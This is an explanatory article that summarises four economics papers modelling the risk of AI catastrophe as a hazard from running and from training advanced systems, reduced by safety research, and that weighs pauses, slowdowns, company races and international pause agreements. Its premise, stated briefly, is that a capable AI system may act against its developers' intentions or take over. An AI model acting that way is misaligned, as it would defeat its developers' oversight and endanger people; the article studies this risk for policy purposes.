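Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, uses this hazard in four papers from October and November 2026. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* and *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* deal with a single laboratory. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* deals with competing companies, and *Agreements Have a Clock* with competing countries. All four use the equation

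λ = [h(F) + k(F) · dF/dt] · e^(−S)

F is capability, on a scale from 0 for an Automated Coder to 1 for AI that dominates top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The equation has three parts:

- h(F) is the state hazard, the risk per month of running a system of capability F. The longer the system is in use, the more chances it has to act against its developers' intentions.
- k(F) is the step hazard, the risk per unit of capability gained. It comes from training a stronger system whose properties nobody yet knows.
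- S is the stock of safety knowledge, which reduces both hazards in the same proportion. Adding ln 2, or about 0.69, to S halves them.

Gan compares development to climbing a mountain, where each day spent high up is dangerous and so is each stretch climbed.

The numbers are the AI Futures Project's judgements, not measurements. In its worked example, development at full speed takes 18 months to go from 0 to 1 on the capability scale and carries a 75% probability of catastrophe. The cumulative hazard H therefore satisfies 1 − e^(−H) = 0.75, so H is ln 4, or 1.386. Gan assumes that this hazard is half state hazard and half step hazard, and that three-quarters of it falls in the upper half of the scale, which AI crosses in the last three months.

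The AI Futures Project also judged that a system of outside risk assessments and government caps would lower the probability to about 40%. Gan treats that system as a 12-month pause at the start, when compute stands still but safety research continues. To get 40%, each month of safety research must remove 8.3% of all later hazard, so a year multiplies that hazard by e^(−1.03), or about 0.36, and reduces it from 1.386 to 0.493. Running the existing system during the pause adds 0.018, and the total of 0.511 gives a probability of 40%.

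The factor of 0.36 is therefore an assumption about how well safety research works, chosen to match somebody's judgement. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* acknowledges that nobody has measured how much safety research reduces the hazard.

### Slowing down and pausing

A laboratory that develops AI at half speed spends twice as long at each level of capability, which doubles its exposure to state hazard. It still gains the same capability in total, so its step hazard stays the same. Slowing down therefore increases total risk if safety research achieves nothing.

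If safety research works, the extra months also bring more knowledge, which lowers both hazards. Whether this makes up for the longer exposure depends on when the danger comes. Suppose development takes ten months and, without safety research, the state and step hazards would each stay at 5% a month. With Gan's rate of safety learning, each hazard contributes 0.34 to the cumulative hazard. At half speed, the state hazard contributes 0.48 and the step hazard 0.24, so the probability of catastrophe rises from 49% to 51%.

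In Gan's calibration, most of the danger comes near the end, so the extra knowledge arrives in time to reduce it. If a laboratory spends 25% of its compute on making AI more capable instead of 50%, it takes 22 months rather than 18, and its risk falls from 75% to 66%.

A pause sets dF/dt to zero, which stops the step hazard at once. The state hazard of the existing system continues, though it falls as safety knowledge grows. If the laboratory later resumes at its old pace, another month of pause reduces total risk when

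m · A > w

Here m is the safety knowledge gained in a month, A is the cumulative hazard still ahead, and w is the current state hazard. At the start, a pause removes 0.086 × 1.386, or 0.119, of hazard and adds only 0.002. Later it removes less and adds more. From about month 16 of the 18, a pause adds more risk than it removes, because the existing system is dangerous to run and little hazard remains for new knowledge to reduce.

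A later pause can be better than an immediate one if stronger models make safety research more productive and early findings stop applying. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, tripling that productivity and losing half of the early knowledge moves the best start of a one-year pause from month 0 to month 9. Waiting until then lowers the remaining risk modestly, from 30% to 27%.

A laboratory can do more safety research without delaying AI by taking the compute from its customers. In Gan's main case, customers give up 11.5% of the service they would have received during the 18 months. Spending more of the extra safety compute early then cuts the risk from 75% to 51% without delaying any capability. Taking the compute from capability research instead would cause a delay. Customers would lose more from that delay than from giving up compute now if they can use more than about 64% of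 all compute once development is complete.

### Compute that grows during a pause

In Gan's model, compute doubles every six months whether or not anyone is training stronger systems, so it quadruples during a one-year pause. A laboratory that pauses at the start and then spends its usual share on capability research finishes only about five months late. It also passes through the dangerous levels faster than it would have without the pause. Even if safety research achieved nothing, the pause would lower the risk by almost five percentage points.

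This benefit depends on step hazard rising only in proportion to speed. If it rises more steeply during a sudden burst of progress, a pause could backfire, because the compute that builds up during the pause could fuel such a burst afterwards. The AI Futures Project warns that progress could be very fast once an international agreement ends.

The laboratory could instead use the extra compute to follow its original schedule one year late. It would then need only 12.5% of its compute for capability research and could put the rest into safety. With Gan's numbers, this lowers the risk to 2%, but customers get nothing for 30 months. Customers lose less, 4% of their service over five years, if the laboratory does 7.5 months of safety research before resuming development, but the risk is then 8%.

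A regulator may want to promise both a ceiling on monthly risk and a limit on delay. Gan's example allows a hazard of 4.9% a month across three companies and a delay of at most 12 months, which gives 30 months in all. Without safety knowledge, the state hazard of the final system would be 57 times the ceiling, so safety research has to halve it almost six times. If all compute goes to safety, each halving takes 2.9 months, so the research takes about 17 months.

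If safety research is less than 57% as productive as assumed, no policy can keep both promises. If it is more than 69% as productive, doing safety research first and then following the original schedule can keep them. Gan does not resolve the cases in between.

A monthly ceiling also allows more risk than it seems to. A hazard of 4.9% a month for 30 months gives a 77% probability of catastrophe. If safety research is weak, a ceiling can raise the total risk, because the laboratory has to slow down so much that the lower monthly risk accumulates over years.

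### Companies that share the danger

A company that speeds up gets all the benefit of finishing earlier, but it shares the added danger with everyone. With N companies, Gan finds that each accepts another month of delay only if the delay lowers its own system's cumulative hazard by at least

N · r + κ · (N − 1) · π

Here r is the monthly discount rate, π is the share of the total value at stake that goes to the winner, and κ measures how much an earlier finish improves a company's odds of winning. With three companies and Gan's values, the minimum is 8.3 percentage points. It drops to 0.25 points for a rule that binds all three equally, because no company gains on a rival.

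If companies race, they finish in 18 months with a 75% risk. Under the best rule for all companies, development takes 69 months and the risk drops to 6%. If the rule can delay AI by at most a year, the risk is 47%. If only one company adopts the slow pace, its rivals slow down a little and the risk falls from 75% to 57%.

The 18 months are an input to this model, because Gan chose κ to make the companies race at that speed. The model also treats AI as a threshold, and the compute each company uses for research determines when it gets there. The only uncertainty is who wins the prize, and a one-year lead multiplies a company's odds against a rival by 2.5.

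Gan applies the model to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI and chip companies signed on 29 September 2026. They agreed to safety controls and audits but not to any limit on speed, so in the model the accord does not slow the race. It could still lower the risk by increasing safety research. But even if every company raised the share of compute it uses for safety from 5% to 25%, the risk would fall only to 54%, partly because the companies would respond by racing faster.

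If every AI company published all its capability findings immediately, development would slow down, because no company could get ahead and each would choose the pace that a common rule would set. In practice, companies publish late and leave things out, and foreign rivals can also read what they publish.

### Countries that agree to pause

Gan's paper on agreements models a leading country and a follower six months behind. The follower does its own research and also closes about 11% of the remaining gap each month by learning from the leader. If the leader halts, the follower has less and less to learn from it, so catching up takes 12 months instead of six.

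If both countries pause, the gap stays the same but the time needed to close it shrinks, because compute keeps growing. A follower that starts cheating one year into the pause needs 8.6 months to catch up, and one that starts after two years needs 5.7 months. Inspectors who take ten months to detect cheating are fast enough at the start of the agreement but too slow a year later.

In Gan's main example, both countries have reason to keep the agreement until month 18.9. After that, the monitoring needed to deter cheating costs more than they gain from cooperating. Halving the cost of monitoring extends the agreement to month 31.8, and doubling it prevents any agreement. These dates depend on invented values for what each country gains by winning, so they illustrate the mechanism rather than predict how long a treaty would last. A possible remedy is for the agreement to freeze the growth of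 compute as well, which would keep the catch-up time at 12 months.

A country that restrains only its own companies can make the world less safe. In the model, a monthly risk ceiling lowers the risk posed by the leader's own AI from 75% to 65%. But if the follower keeps racing, the ceiling raises the global risk from 80% to 97%. The ceiling slows the leader near the end, which gives the follower time to build a similarly capable system with less safety knowledge.

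The results also depend on when the danger ends. A two-year joint pause leaves a 7% global risk if the first country to finish can protect everyone from the other's AI, but a 79% risk if the danger lasts until both have finished.

### Changing the weights

Nobody knows whether state and step hazard contribute equally, so the table varies the share of state hazard while keeping the total risk at full speed at 75%. The last column comes from Gan's paper on racing, and the others follow from his equations. Each row adjusts the productivity of safety research so that the 12-month pause still gives a 40% risk, except where safety research achieves nothing.

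| State hazard's share | Risk if development takes 30 months | Same, if safety research achieves nothing | Last month when a pause lowers risk | Risk under the best common rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 45% | 78% | 16.6 | 4.6% |
| 50% | 47% | 80% | 15.9 | 5.8% |
| 75% | 49% | 83% | 15.3 | 7.0% |

The result depends little on the weights but heavily on whether safety research works. Stretching development from 18 to 30 months lowers the risk by more than 25 percentage points if safety research works as well as Gan assumes, but raises the risk if it achieves nothing.

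The results differ more when all the danger is of one kind. A pause could never add risk if all the danger were step hazard, whereas a slowdown without useful safety research would raise the risk to 85% if it were all state hazard.

Estimates of the total risk also differ. Samotsvety's forecasters gave a 25% chance of a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100, while the median answers in surveys of AI researchers are 5% to 10%. If the risk is 25% at full speed, the plan that takes compute from customers lowers it to 14%, and the best common rule for three companies lowers it to 3.8%.

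The agreement between countries is more fragile. At a full-speed risk of 25%, it holds for only the first few days at Gan's baseline monitoring cost, because the countries have less to gain from cooperating. At 75%, it holds only from about month 6 to month 10. Before month 6, a race would be so dangerous that the leader would rather let the follower cheat than restart its own programme, so threatening to restart would not deter the follower.
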